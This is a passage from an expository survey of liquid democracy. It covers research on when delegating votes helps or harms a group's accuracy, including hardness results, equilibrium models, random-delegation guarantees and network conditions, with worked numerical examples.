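Caragiannis and Micha considered their other objection more important. In their example, just under half of the voters are isolated and always wrong. The rest form a star whose leaves are slightly more competent than its centre. Take 100 isolated voters, 100 leaves with competence 0.99 and a centre with competence 0.98. The correct side needs all 101 votes from the star. Under direct voting it gets them with probability

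$$0.98 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 0.36.$$

If all the leaves delegate to the centre, the group is right with probability 0.98, although every delegation went to a less competent person.

Average competence in this electorate is slightly below one half, so the expected number of correct votes falls just short of a majority. Concentrating votes helps the group here because it makes the total vary more, which raises the chance of a correct majority. Concentration is dangerous when the expected number is comfortably above half, because the added variation can then produce a wrong majority.

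A five-voter example shows that the problem can arise even when the electorate has a reasonable chance of being right. Voter 1 is always right, but nobody knows her. Voters 2, 3, 4 and 5 have competences 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Voter 4 can delegate to 2 or 3, and voter 5 can delegate to 3.

| Delegations | Probability of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.795 |
| 4 → 2 | 0.675 |
| 4 → 3 | 0.775 |
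| 5 → 3 | 0.790 |
| 4 → 3 and 5 → 3 | 0.700 |
| 4 → 2 and 5 → 3 | 0.850 |

Any single delegation makes the group less accurate, even one to a more competent voter. The best arrangement combines two of these delegations, one of which goes from a voter with competence 0.6 to one with 0.5. This works because voters 2 and 3 then hold two votes each, and either can form a majority with voter 1. Voter 4 could not discover this by comparing her competence with her neighbours', or even by working out the effect of her delegation if everyone else voted directly.

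### How hard it is to find the best delegations

With five voters one can check every arrangement, but for large networks Caragiannis and Micha proved that it is NP-hard to get within 1/16 of the best achievable probability of a correct decision. In their construction, one voter is always right and everyone else has competence one half. The best conceivable arrangement splits the votes of everyone else equally between two of them, so that the group is wrong only if both are, and is right with probability 3/4. Any other arrangement achieves at most 11/16. They designed the network so that an exactly equal split is possible only if a certain logical formula can be made true, and deciding whether it can is a standard hard problem.

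They asked why voters acting independently should be expected to find the truth if a coordinator cannot. But a group can miss the best arrangement and still do better than under direct voting. In *When Can Liquid Democracy Unveil the Truth?*, Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues (2021) were also less troubled by the result, because most non-trivial problems that combine networks with probabilities are hard.

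They nevertheless proved a stronger version for electorates in which some voters have competence below one half. No efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best probability, however small, unless every problem in the class NP has an efficient algorithm. In their construction, the group succeeds only if several blocks of votes are all cast correctly. The blocks can delegate to people with competence one half, and the group's chances are better when fewer such people serve all the blocks. If three are enough, the group succeeds with probability of about 1/8, but an algorithm that can only find a solution with six gets about 1/64. Finding the smallest number is a well-known hard problem called set cover.

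If no voter is below one half, however, direct voting is right at least half the time, so it achieves at least half of the best possible probability. Even if some voters are below one half, the same guarantee holds when everybody delegates to the most competent voter. This is possible if the network is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of acquaintances leads from each voter to every other. If even the most competent voter is below one half, this arrangement is the best one, because pooling the judgements of people who are usually wrong makes the group more reliably wrong. The guarantee is weak, though, since a coin toss would also meet it.

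Becker and colleagues then simulated random networks of 11 to 201 voters. On average, a tenth of the voters were experts with competence around 0.7, a fifth were misinformed with competence around 0.3, and the rest were around 0.5. Average competence was therefore about 0.48, and at that level a majority of 201 voters is right less than 30 per cent of the time. Delegation did far better, even when nobody coordinated it and each voter chose at random between voting and delegating to more competent neighbours.

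This is evidence that delegation can lead an electorate to the right answer when it would otherwise be wrong, but it depends on misinformed voters recognising competence, which Caragiannis and Micha had denied. Becker and colleagues think some problems come with objective signs of expertise that everyone can acknowledge. If the misinformed fifth had delegated to people even more misinformed, the results would presumably have been much less favourable.

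### Are the bad cases rare?

Butterworth and Booth (2022), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, argued that Caragiannis and Micha's critique has little or no relevance to the real world. They think people choose delegates by trust and reputation rather than by agreement on the issue. A mathematics PhD student with competence 0.3 on a technical question would still delegate to a professor with 0.9, not to an undergraduate with 0.1. Most delegations would also be standing ones, made before the issue came up, so voters would have no opinion on it by which to choose a delegate.

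They estimate that, for these reasons, the critique would not apply to 99 per cent of delegations. The figure is a guess, extrapolated from German Pirate Party data that do not distinguish standing delegations from those made for a particular vote. Their argument is reasonable for mathematics, where nearly everyone agrees on who the experts are. On a disputed political question, people may trust different experts, and a standing delegation to someone with a similar outlook can pass on a shared mistake without the voter considering the issue. Butterworth and Booth expect voters to learn over time which experts are charlatans, but voters can do that only if they find out which decisions were correct.

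They also argue that structures like the star would be small parts of a much larger network, and that the jury theorem would then guarantee the right result. This works for the five-voter example, which has an average competence of 0.66. If 21 separate copies vote together, the group is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time under any of the six arrangements in the table.

It fails for the star, where average competence is below one half. Enlarging the electorate to 1,000 isolated voters, 1,000 leaves and a centre lowers the accuracy of direct voting from 0.36 to about 0.00004. Butterworth and Booth suggest that a mirror image of the star, with every competence reversed, would occur equally often and cancel its effect. In the mirror image of the 201-voter star, the isolated voters are always right, the leaves have competence 0.01 and the centre has 0.02. Direct voting is right with probability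 0.64, but this falls to 0.02 if the leaves delegate to the more competent centre. Direct voting does average one half across the star and its mirror image, but a policy of delegating whenever a neighbour is more competent averages only 0.19, because it gives 0.36 in the star, where no such delegation is possible, and 0.02 in the mirror image.

Even if average competence is well above one half, the jury theorem requires independent errors, and shared misleading evidence would limit accuracy however many people voted. The theorem also requires each voter's weight to stay small. Butterworth and Booth expect about 90 per cent of votes to be delegated, so the average casting voter would carry ten votes. That is harmless in a large electorate if the weights are equal, but not if a few people hold most of the votes. They accept this and ask for a minimum number of casting voters and a cap on weight.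 Their reply therefore defends liquid democracy with a cap, and is much weaker for systems without one.

### Voting against one's own judgement

In all these models, a rule determines who delegates, and those who cast votes report their honest judgement. Economists usually ask instead what people would choose to do. In *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023) credit Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) with showing that sincere voting is not always rational in Condorcet's setting, even for people who only want the right answer.

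The reason is that a vote matters only when it changes the outcome. Suppose a jury of twelve convicts only if everyone votes guilty. Each juror's private impression is right with probability 0.7, and guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if the other eleven vote guilty. If they are voting sincerely, there are eleven impressions of guilt against her one of innocence, and the odds of guilt are

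$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{10} \approx 4{,}800 \text{ to } 1.$$

She should vote guilty. But if every juror reasons like this, their votes no longer reveal what they think, so the calculation no longer holds. The solution has to be a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1996 that poorly informed voters may prefer to abstain even when voting takes no money or effort. In a two-person committee, suppose one member always knows the answer and the other has competence 0.6. If both vote and a coin breaks ties, the committee is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the less informed member abstains, it is always right. Her vote can change the decision only when she is wrong, by creating a tie that the coin may break incorrectly.

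### Delegating to save effort

Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner (2018), in *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy*, built a game in which delegating saves a voter the effort of voting well. Each voter wants an accurate vote cast on his or her behalf with little effort, and nobody is trying to make the group's decision correct.

Suppose Ana would vote with competence 0.8 and Ben with 0.7, they want the same outcome, and the effort of voting lowers each one's payoff by 0.15. If Ana votes and Ben delegates to her, her payoff is 0.65 and his is 0.8. If Ben votes and Ana delegates to him, his payoff is 0.55 and hers is 0.7. If they delegate to each other, the loop gives both 0.5, the value of a random guess. The first two arrangements are both equilibria. The less competent person votes in the second, but Ana would lose by taking over from him.

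Bloembergen and colleagues proved that an equilibrium without randomisation exists if each person's better option is fixed, or if voting takes no effort. When voting takes no effort, suppose people change their delegations one at a time, and only to improve their own accuracy. No such change makes anyone else's vote less accurate, so the changes eventually stop. This argument fails when effort matters, because someone may switch to a less accurate delegate to avoid work, which also makes their followers' votes less accurate. Bloembergen and colleagues left the general case open.

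They also compared the highest average accuracy of people's votes with the lowest that an equilibrium can produce. The ratio lies between 1 and 2 and can come close to 2. For example, one person might vote effortlessly with competence 0.52, while each of the others could become certain of the answer through effort valued at 0.49. Investigating is then worth 0.51 to each of them and delegating is worth 0.52, so they all delegate to the first person. If one of them had investigated and the rest had delegated to that person, almost everyone's vote would have been correct.

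Even without effort costs, a group can become less accurate as its members' individual votes become more accurate. In simulations with 250 voters of average competence 0.75, direct voting was almost certain to be right. When voters could keep revising their choices, all their votes ended up with the most competent person in the network (competence about 0.89). No one was worse off by their own standard, but the group's probability of error had risen from almost zero to 0.11. When people chose only once and simultaneously, denser networks made the average vote more accurate but the majority less accurate, because fewer people cast votes. Adding an average effort cost of just 0.025 left up to half of the voters in delegation loops in the densest networks.

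### Voters who share a goal

In Dhillon and colleagues' model, unlike in this game, voters called "independents" want the group to choose correctly. Voting is free, and everyone may vote, abstain or delegate. When voters' competences are known, the best equilibrium under liquid democracy is at least as accurate as the best under direct voting. The proof relies on McLennan's result that the most accurate combination of choices available is an equilibrium, because no voter can make the group more accurate by changing only her own choice. Liquid democracy permits every choice that direct voting does, so its best combination is at least as accurate.

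They considered a group with one expert, where everyone else has the same, lower competence, and worked out the best equilibrium in which voters treat the two options alike. In it, the expert holds the number of votes given by Nitzan and Paroush's formula for optimal weights, rounded down, or a bare majority if that is fewer. If the expert's competence is 0.9 and everyone else's is 0.6, the formula gives about 5.4 votes, so the expert should hold five, their own and four delegated ones, however large the group is.

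A voter deciding whether to be the fifth to delegate can use the same reasoning as the juror. Her choice matters only if she disagrees with the expert and the other votes are balanced. Since the expert already has five votes, the evidence against the expert, including her own, must then amount to six ordinary judgements. That outweighs the expert's judgement, which is worth 5.4, so she should cast her own vote. The fourth person was right to delegate because the evidence against the expert would have amounted to only five.

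Delegation by people with no information does not reduce accuracy. Dhillon and colleagues describe a group of four experts, with competences 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, and some uninformed members. The best rule is to follow the first expert unless the other three all disagree. The group follows this rule if one uninformed member delegates to the first expert and the other uninformed members abstain. It is then right with probability 0.821, compared with 0.807 if only the three best experts vote.

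The difficulty is coordination. If four of a hundred identical voters should delegate, nothing in the model determines which four. Liquid democracy also has bad equilibria, as in a committee of nine with one expert of competence 0.7 and eight others of 0.6:

| Arrangement | Probability of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 0.757 |
| One person delegates to the expert (best equilibrium that treats the options alike) | 0.759 |
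| Two delegate to the expert and three others pair off with non-experts | 0.720 |
| Everyone delegates to the expert | 0.700 |
| Everyone delegates to one non-expert | 0.600 |

Every row except the first is an equilibrium. In the third row, the expert has three votes, one more than is ideal, and the other casting voters have two each, which restores the balance between them but leaves five voters' judgements unused. In the last row, nobody can take enough votes away from the non-expert to change the result, so nobody has a reason to move. In this committee, the possible gain over direct voting is 0.002 and the possible loss is 0.157. The theorem about the best equilibrium is correct, but it gives little reassurance without a reason to expect voters to reach that equilibrium.

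Dhillon and colleagues identify one situation in which independents should delegate. If one independent is known to be certain of the answer, or knows more than all the other independents combined, delegating to that person is a good choice whatever the others do. Suppose a committee has three partisans of option A, one partisan of B, one independent who knows the answer and four who don't. Under direct voting, two of the four would have to vote for B regardless of their own views, to cancel A's lead, and the other two would have to abstain. With delegation, all four can give their votes to the expert, whose five votes always decide the outcome.

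### Partisans in disguise

The partisans in that committee are harmless because everyone knows who they are. In reality, a partisan may look like an impartial expert. Suppose a possible delegate has probability $s$ of being an impartial expert with competence 0.9, and is otherwise a partisan who is equally likely to favour either option. The delegate's vote is then right with probability 0.5 + 0.4$s$. A voter with competence 0.6 would get a more accurate vote by delegating only if $s$ is above one quarter.

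Dhillon and colleagues proved that the best equilibrium under liquid democracy is still at least as accurate as the best under direct voting when competences and loyalties are private. In their example, a committee of three contains one partisan whose side is unknown. Each of the other two members may be a perfectly informed independent, an uninformed independent or a partisan of either side. An uninformed independent in either of these two seats delegates to the other. If the other member is an informed independent, that member then has two votes and the committee is certain to be right, whereas without delegation it would be right three times in four. Delegating never makes a correct decision less likely, because an uninformed member's choice affects the chance of one only if the other member is informed.

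No system that gives everyone the same number of votes can match that result. But when all voters share a goal and only their competence is private, letting people cast a fraction of their vote can work better than delegation. Suppose two members of a committee have modest competence and a third may or may not be certain of the answer. Members with modest competence cast 0.4 of a vote, and a member who is certain casts a whole one. A third member who is certain then outvotes the other two by 1 to 0.8. If nobody is certain, the votes are equal and the majority decides. The other two don't need to know whether the third is certain, as they would to decide whether to delegate.

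## Guarantees for random delegation, 2021 to 2025

Many of the failures described so far occur in electorates constructed to produce them. Kahng and colleagues had left open how well delegation does on average. In 2021, Daniel Halpern, Joseph Halpern, Ali Jadbabaie, Elchanan Mossel, Ariel Procaccia and Manon Revel answered a version of that question in a draft of *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*. They proved that three patterns of delegation almost never do noticeable harm in a large, typical electorate.

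The journal *Management Science* published the paper in 2025, with the political scientist Adam Berinsky as a seventh author. The published version keeps the draft's theorems and adds six experiments and an extension to some social networks. It also replaces the term delegation "mechanisms" with "models", because the rules describe what voters do rather than prescribe it. It removes an inconsistency in the draft, which introduced the third model as one in which competent people delegate less often, although the theorem about it assumed that everyone delegates with the same probability.

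### Two functions in place of a network

In the model, each voter's competence is a random draw from one fixed distribution, independent of everyone else's. There is no social network, so anyone can delegate to anyone. Two functions describe behaviour:

- A voter with competence $x$ delegates with probability $q(x)$ and otherwise votes in person.
- A voter who delegates gives every other voter a score $\varphi(x,y)$, where $y$ is the other voter's competence, and picks a delegate at random with probabilities proportional to the scores.

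Suppose a voter has three possible delegates, with competences 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the score is the delegate's competence $y$, she picks them with probabilities 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45. If the score is 1 for everyone, she picks each with probability one third.

The functions in Halpern and colleagues' model summarise the effect of reputation and other tacit knowledge, including the chance that one voter has heard of another. The model does not assume that voters know the numbers involved or calculate with them.

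The model treats delegation loops as harshly as possible. Everyone on a loop, and everyone whose chain of delegations leads into one, loses their vote, but the number of correct votes needed for a majority stays the same. In effect, they all vote for the wrong option. Suppose Ana and Ben in the sailing club delegate to each other and Eve delegates to Ana. Only Chloe and Dev cast votes, and a majority of five needs three, so the group counts as wrong however they vote. This rule can only make delegation look worse, so a guarantee proved under it does not depend on lenient treatment of loops.

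### What the guarantees promise

The competences and delegations determine the gain. Both are random here, so the gain is random too, and the two requirements of Kahng and colleagues must also account for how likely different gains are. The definitions of both requirements refer to a class of distributions, which in all three theorems is the class of continuous distributions.

- **Probabilistic do no harm:** for every distribution in the class and every ε, δ > 0 there is a size $n_0$ such that an electorate of $n \ge n_0$ voters has gain at least −ε with probability above 1 − δ.
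- **Probabilistic positive gain:** there is a distribution in the class such that for every ε, δ > 0 there is a size $n_0$ such that an electorate of $n \ge n_0$ voters has gain at least 1 − ε with probability above 1 − δ.

The do-no-harm condition is weaker than the original because it allows delegation to harm a few unlucky electorates. It also allows $n_0$ to depend on the distribution, so no single size is guaranteed to be safe for all distributions. The positive-gain condition is stronger in one respect, because the gain must approach 1, the largest possible value, whereas Kahng and colleagues required only some fixed amount above zero.

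### The core lemma

One lemma does the work for all three models. Write $w_i$ for voter $i$'s weight, which is zero for anyone who delegates. A model does no harm if, for every distribution in the class, two conditions hold with a probability that tends to 1 as $n$ grows. The largest weight must grow more slowly than the electorate:

$$\max_i w_i \le C(n), \qquad \text{where } \frac{C(n)}{n} \to 0.$$

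And delegation must raise average competence, counting each casting voter once for every vote carried, by a fixed amount $2\alpha > 0$:

$$\sum_i w_i p_i - \sum_i p_i \ge 2\alpha n.$$

The two sums are the expected numbers of correct votes with and without delegation. Under direct voting, the actual number in a large electorate is almost always within $\alpha n$ of its expected value. With delegation, the variance is at most $nC(n)/4$, because the weights add up to at most $n$ and none exceeds $C(n)$. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance of falling short by $\alpha n$ or more to

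$$\frac{C(n)}{4\alpha^2 n},$$

which tends to zero. This is a cruder relative of the earlier bound for weighted votes.

Direct voting almost always produces fewer correct votes than the point halfway between the two expected values, and delegated voting almost always produces more. If a majority requires more than the halfway point, direct voting is almost certainly wrong, so delegation can hardly make the result less accurate. If a majority requires less, delegated voting is almost certainly right. Delegation therefore can't do noticeable harm in either case. For example, if delegation raises average competence from 0.45 to 0.51, the halfway point is 0.48, which is below one half, so direct voting almost certainly fails. If it raises the average from 0.48 to 0.54, the halfway point is 0.51, so delegated voting almost certainly succeeds.

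Positive gain needs, in addition to the limit on weights, one distribution for which delegation carries the average across one half with room to spare on both sides:

$$\sum_i p_i + \alpha n \;\le\; \frac n2 \;\le\; \sum_i w_i p_i - \alpha n.$$

Direct voting is then almost certainly wrong and delegated voting almost certainly right.

### Where the gain comes from

Leaving aside averages of exactly one half, the lemma divides large electorates into three cases.

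| Average competence | Accuracy of direct voting tends to | Accuracy of delegated voting tends to | Gain tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above one half before and after delegation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Below one half before, above it after | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Below one half before and after | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the limit, delegation improves accuracy only in the middle row. In the top row, direct voting already approaches perfect accuracy by Condorcet's theorem, so delegation cannot improve on it. In the bottom row, delegation makes people better informed, but not by enough to matter in a large vote. "Positive gain" therefore means that some distribution belongs in the middle row, but it does not establish how many real questions do.

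*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* points out in a footnote that the top row needs only part of the lemma. If the weights stay small enough and average competence stays above one half, delegation does no harm in the limit, even if it lowers that average from, say, 0.6 to 0.55. The fixed rise in average competence matters for distributions whose mean is close to one half. When the mean is exactly one half, direct voting is right half the time on average over electorates, while any fixed rise makes the delegated vote almost certain to be right.

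### Upward delegation

The first model is closest to Kahng and colleagues' model. Every voter delegates with the same probability $d$, strictly between 0 and 1, to a random voter from all those more competent. So loops are impossible, and the most competent voter always votes.

To simulate this, line the voters up from most to least competent and let them choose in turn. Here is one possible run with seven voters and $d = \tfrac12$:

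| Voter | Competence | Choice | Weights so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Votes, as nobody is more competent | 1 |
| 2 | 0.65 | Votes | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0.55 | Delegates to voter 1 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 0.45 | Votes | 2, 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0.40 | Delegates to voter 3, whose vote went to voter 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
| 6 | 0.35 | Delegates to voter 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 7 | 0.20 | Votes | 3, 2, 1, 1 |

When voter 6 delegates, they choose one of five people at random. Choosing voter 1, 3 or 5 gives the vote to voter 1, so voter 1 receives it with probability 3/5, and voters 2 and 4 with probability 1/5 each. A group's chance of receiving the next delegation is proportional to its size. Probability theorists call this preferential attachment, or an infinite Pólya urn process, in which each new ball either starts a new bin or joins an existing one with probability proportional to the number of balls already in it.

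In this run, average competence rises from 0.486 to 0.621 and the probability of a correct decision from 0.466 to 0.689. If voter 6 had joined voter 1's group, voter 1 would have held four of the seven votes and decided alone, and the decision would have been correct with probability 0.8. Concentrating votes does not reduce accuracy here because there are only seven voters and the others are not very competent.

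In a large electorate the question is how big the biggest group gets. A group that starts with the $k$-th most competent voter has an expected final size of about $(n/k)^d$. With 10,000 voters and $d = \tfrac12$, the hundredth most competent voter can expect to carry about 10 votes if she votes in person. The most competent voter's expected weight follows the same recurrence as that of the first person to join in the model by Gölz and colleagues, with order of competence in place of order of arrival. It is close to $n^d/\Gamma(1+d)$, where Γ is the gamma function and the denominator is always between 0.88 and 1. Kürsten (2015), in *Random Recursive Trees and the Elephant Random Walk*, derived exact formulas for the mean and second moment of this group's size while studying an equivalent process in physics. As a share of all votes, the most competent voter's expected weight is:

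| Probability of delegating | 10,000 voters | 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.7 | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 26% |

Every row tends to zero, as the lemma requires, but the bottom row does so slowly. Butterworth and Booth guessed that people would delegate about 90 per cent of votes. At that rate, one person in an electorate of a million would expect to hold a quarter of the total.

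Halpern and colleagues split the groups by age to bound them all at once. They limit the earliest groups through their expected sizes. Later groups start when the urn already holds many balls, and a comparison with a simpler two-bin urn shows that they stay small. The largest weight is therefore almost always below $n^\delta$, for any δ above $(3+d)/4$. This bound is enough for the lemma, but it greatly overstates the weights. For $d = \tfrac12$ and a million voters, it allows a single voter to carry up to about 178,000 votes. If weights were that large and average competence rose from 0.48 to 0.54, the Chebyshev bound above would guarantee an error rate below 5 per cent only with about 10³⁰ voters.

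The true order of growth is probably $n^d$, at least when $d$ is above one half. Gu and Yuan (2024), in *Size distribution of clusters in site-percolation on random recursive tree*, proved this rate for a closely related process, in which chance removes people instead of delegations. There is also a quicker route to the guarantee, because the variance depends on the sum of squared weights and not on the largest weight alone. If $Q_t$ is the expected sum of squares once $t$ voters have chosen, then

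$$Q_{t+1} = \left(1+\frac{2d}{t}\right)Q_t + 1.$$

For $d = \tfrac12$ the solution is $Q_n = n\,(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n)$, which is about 14 million for a million voters and a vanishing share of $n^2$ as $n$ grows. By this measure, a delegated vote among a million voters is about as steady as a direct vote among 70,000. For larger $d$, $Q_n$ grows like $n^{2d}$, still more slowly than $n^2$.

The other condition, a fixed rise in average competence, holds for any continuous distribution. A fixed share of voters lies below one level of competence, and another fixed share lies above a higher level. A fixed proportion of the weaker group will delegate to the stronger one, and no voter offsets this gain by delegating to someone less competent.

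When competences are spread evenly over a range and $d = \tfrac12$, one can calculate the rise from each voter's shortfall from the top of the range. A voter who keeps the vote leaves the shortfall unchanged, while one who delegates passes it to someone with half the shortfall on average, who may delegate in turn. If the whole process multiplies the average shortfall by $c$, then $c = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac c2$, so $c = \tfrac23$. For competences between 0.30 and 0.66, the average shortfall falls from 0.18 to 0.12, and average competence rises from 0.48 to 0.54.

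The next table applies this to three electorates, each spread evenly over a range of 0.36. The figures for delegated voting are approximations based on the expected sum of squared weights.

| Average before → after | 101 voters, direct | 101 voters, delegated | 10,001 voters, direct | 10,001 voters, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.48 → 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
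| 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

At 101 voters, delegation lowers the first electorate's accuracy by about five percentage points, although every delegation went to someone more competent. Probabilistic do no harm permits this because the loss disappears as the electorate grows. Delegation raises the last electorate's accuracy by about 34 points at 101 voters and by almost nothing at 10,001. The effect of delegation in a small electorate can therefore be much better or much worse than in the limit.

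### Confidence-based delegation

The second model assumes that voters have some idea of their own competence but know nothing about anyone else's. A voter with competence $x$ delegates with probability $q(x)$, which falls as $x$ rises, and chooses the delegate at random.

It may seem odd that handing votes to random people could help. It does because a chain ends only when it reaches someone who votes in person, and competent people are more likely to do that. The average competence of those who keep their votes is

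$$\mu^* = \frac{E[(1-q(x))\,x]}{E[1-q(x)]},$$

which is higher than the overall average whenever $q$ decreases with competence. In the electorate with competences between 0.30 and 0.66, suppose that $q$ falls in a straight line from 1 at the bottom to 0 at the top. Half of the voters then delegate and $\mu^*$ is 0.54, the same average as under upward delegation.

The weights are much smaller, however. A voter's weight includes herself, the people who delegate to her, the people who delegate to them, and so on. If an average voter delegates with probability $d$, each person attracts about $d$ delegations on average, so each generation of delegators tends to be smaller than the last and the total averages $1/(1-d)$. Halpern and colleagues compare this with a standard branching process, a model of family trees that die out, in which the chance of a large family falls exponentially with its size.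 The largest of $n$ families is then only of order $\log n$. When half the voters delegate, the largest weight should be around 25 among 10,000 voters and around 45 among a million. Under upward delegation, the most competent voter's expected weight would be about 113 in the smaller electorate and 1,130 in the larger.

Loops can occur in this model, but they are rare because a voter would have to delegate to someone in her own tree of followers, which is small relative to a large electorate. The proof shows that, with $n$ voters, loops almost always lose no more than about $\log^3 n$ votes, a share of the total that shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. The typical loss is far smaller. If half the voters delegate, the expected loss is about one vote, regardless of the size of the electorate.

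### General continuous delegation

In the third model, everyone delegates with the same probability $d$, and the score $\varphi(x,y)$ is positive, continuous and increasing in $y$. More competent people are more likely to receive delegations, but unlike in the upward model, some voters mistakenly delegate to people less competent than themselves. According to the published version, the model can be extended to let $q$ fall with competence too.

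The largest weight is again of order $\log n$. The proof sorts voters into a finite number of competence bands and follows a branching process with a different type for each band. A very competent voter may attract more than one direct delegation on average, but the people who delegate to her are mostly less attractive as delegates, and over several generations the expected number of delegations shrinks by a factor of about $d$ per generation. Continuity keeps the score between two positive limits, so nobody is vastly more attractive than average. Upward delegation has no such bound. The second most competent voter has only one possible delegate and the third has only two, so the most competent voters accumulate much more weight.

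It is harder to prove that average competence rises in this model than in the others, because a competent voter with many followers may delegate to someone less competent and pass on all the followers' votes too. Most such groups of followers are small, so the effects of these delegations nearly average out in a large electorate.

The theorem requires only that the score increase with competence, however slightly, but in practice how well people recognise competence matters far more than this condition suggests. If half the voters in the earlier electorate with average competence 0.48 delegate, and the score is proportional to competence, the average rises to about 0.491, which is still in the bottom row of the three cases. If the score is proportional to the square of competence, the average rises to about 0.5015, which is in the middle row. The probability that the delegated vote is right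 then approaches 1 as the electorate grows, but it would take more than a million voters to reach 95 per cent.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Halpern and colleagues defend omitting a network by pointing out that in a connected world people have often heard of experts they have never met. The published version also allows for a network, provided that acquaintance runs in one direction and each voter's acquaintances are a random sample of the electorate. The number of acquaintances may vary as long as very large numbers are sufficiently rare. Real networks do not meet these conditions, because friends tend to have other friends in common and some people are known to almost everybody.

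The extension fails if acquaintance is mutual. Suppose that each voter has five acquaintances and that half of all voters delegate, each to an acquaintance chosen at random. A voter belongs to a two-person loop with probability ½ × ½ × ⅕ = 0.05. Including the people who delegate into these loops, about 8.3 per cent of votes are lost. If the casting voters have an average competence of 0.54, the expected number of correct votes is about 49.5 per cent of the electorate, just short of a majority. This result depends on the harsh rule that votes caught in loops are lost. A system that warned people about loops and let them vote instead would avoid the problem.

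It is equally important that the share of people who vote in person stays fixed as the electorate grows. Suppose that, under upward delegation, each person voted in person with probability $1/\ln n$, which is about 7 per cent for a million voters and falls slowly as $n$ grows. The most competent voter would then hold, on average, about 37 per cent of the votes in any large electorate, violating the limit on weights. The share voting in person could fall in this way if people in larger electorates felt that their own judgement mattered less.

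The proofs also assume that casting voters err independently. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* acknowledges that this is unrealistic and leaves relaxing the assumption to future work. Gilbert and colleagues have since studied a model without it. Both halves of the argument depend on the assumption, because if casting voters shared a source of error, small weights would not be enough to keep the number of correct votes close to its expected value, and direct voting would no longer be nearly perfect in the top row.

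### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

Upward delegation is a local mechanism in the sense of Kahng and colleagues, apart from their margin α, so their theorem applies and it must do harm in some electorates, such as the star. If the leaves have competence 2/3 and delegate half of the time, the centre holds about half of the votes. When the centre is wrong, the remaining leaves cast correct votes amounting to only about a third of the total, so the group decides wrongly, just as it would if the leaves always delegated.

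The same rule passes the new test because anyone in the new electorates can delegate to anyone, so no small group has to receive every delegation. In the star, the network itself causes the catastrophic concentration. The published paper's discussion of its experiments blurs this point by saying that upward delegation leads to a "catastrophic concentration of power", even though the paper's first theorem shows that the weights stay within limits.

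The other difference is that the distribution of competence is fixed before the electorate grows. The earlier example with a million voters worked only because the vote was nearly tied. For a small shift of votes to remain able to change the result in ever larger electorates, average competence has to keep moving closer to one half. With a fixed distribution, the average stays the same while the random variation in the share of correct votes shrinks.

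## Delegation in social networks and under shared errors, 2025 to 2026

The guarantees for random delegation assume that anyone can delegate to anyone and that casting voters err independently. Since 2025 a group of computer scientists has relaxed each assumption in turn. Their results are fairly complete for networks but leave more conditions unresolved for shared errors.

### Networks on which delegation is safe

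Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?*, returned to Kahng and colleagues' model, in which voters delegate only to acquaintances they approve (those more competent by a margin α). No local mechanism is both safe and useful on every network, so Chatterjee and colleagues looked for kinds of network on which a simple local mechanism is both. They did not assume that competences are drawn at random, so "do no harm" keeps its original, strict meaning, but only for networks of the given kind.

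| Network | When a voter delegates | Competences for which this does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows everyone | On approving at least a set number of people | Any |
| Random, with $d$ acquaintances each | On approving at least a set fraction of acquaintances | Any |
| Nobody has more than $n^{\alpha/(2+\varepsilon)}$ acquaintances | Under any rule | Between β and 1 − β |
| Nobody has fewer than $n^{\varepsilon}$ acquaintances | On approving at least two thirds of acquaintances | Between β and 1 − β |

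Here ε and β are fixed positive numbers, which can be small. Except in the third row, a voter who delegates picks one of the approved people at random.

The threshold in the first row keeps a single expert from receiving everyone else's votes. If voters delegate only when they approve at least 20 people, and the expert is the only person they approve, they keep their votes. With 20 such experts, everyone else delegates, but their votes are spread across all 20. The threshold has to grow with the electorate because a majority of 20 experts will still sometimes be wrong, however many people follow them.

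In a random network, even the best expert has only $d$ acquaintances, so few votes can reach her. Chatterjee and colleagues fix the voters' competences before drawing the network, which rules out a network in which the weaker voters all know the same few people.

The third row limits how many votes can reach one person. Each delegation raises competence by at least α, so a chain has at most 1/α steps. If nobody has more than Δ acquaintances, the largest possible weight is of order

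$$\Delta^{1/\alpha},$$

and the limit in the table keeps this below $\sqrt n$. That is a very tight limit. With a million voters and a margin of 0.2, the formula allows three acquaintances each. With a margin of 0.1 it allows one.

The last row is closer to real life because it only requires people to know enough others. For a million voters and ε = ¼, everyone needs at least 32 acquaintances, and someone with 32 acquaintances delegates only after approving at least 22 of them. The number of people a voter must approve before delegating therefore grows with the electorate, whereas it stayed fixed in the impossibility proof.

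In the earlier electorate of a million voters, when all 40,000 leaves delegate, letting each choose among 22 centres instead of two lowers the probability of error from 0.09 to about 0.008. Direct voting is still more accurate, but the loss from delegation keeps shrinking if voters in larger electorates have more acquaintances.

### The average and the spread

Delegation changes both the expected number of correct votes and how much the actual number varies. In the star with 101 voters, direct voting produces about 67 correct votes on average, with a typical deviation of about 5. A majority needs 51, so the group is almost always right. If all the leaves delegate to the centre, the average rises to about 81, but the actual number is either 101 or 0, so the typical deviation rises to about 40.

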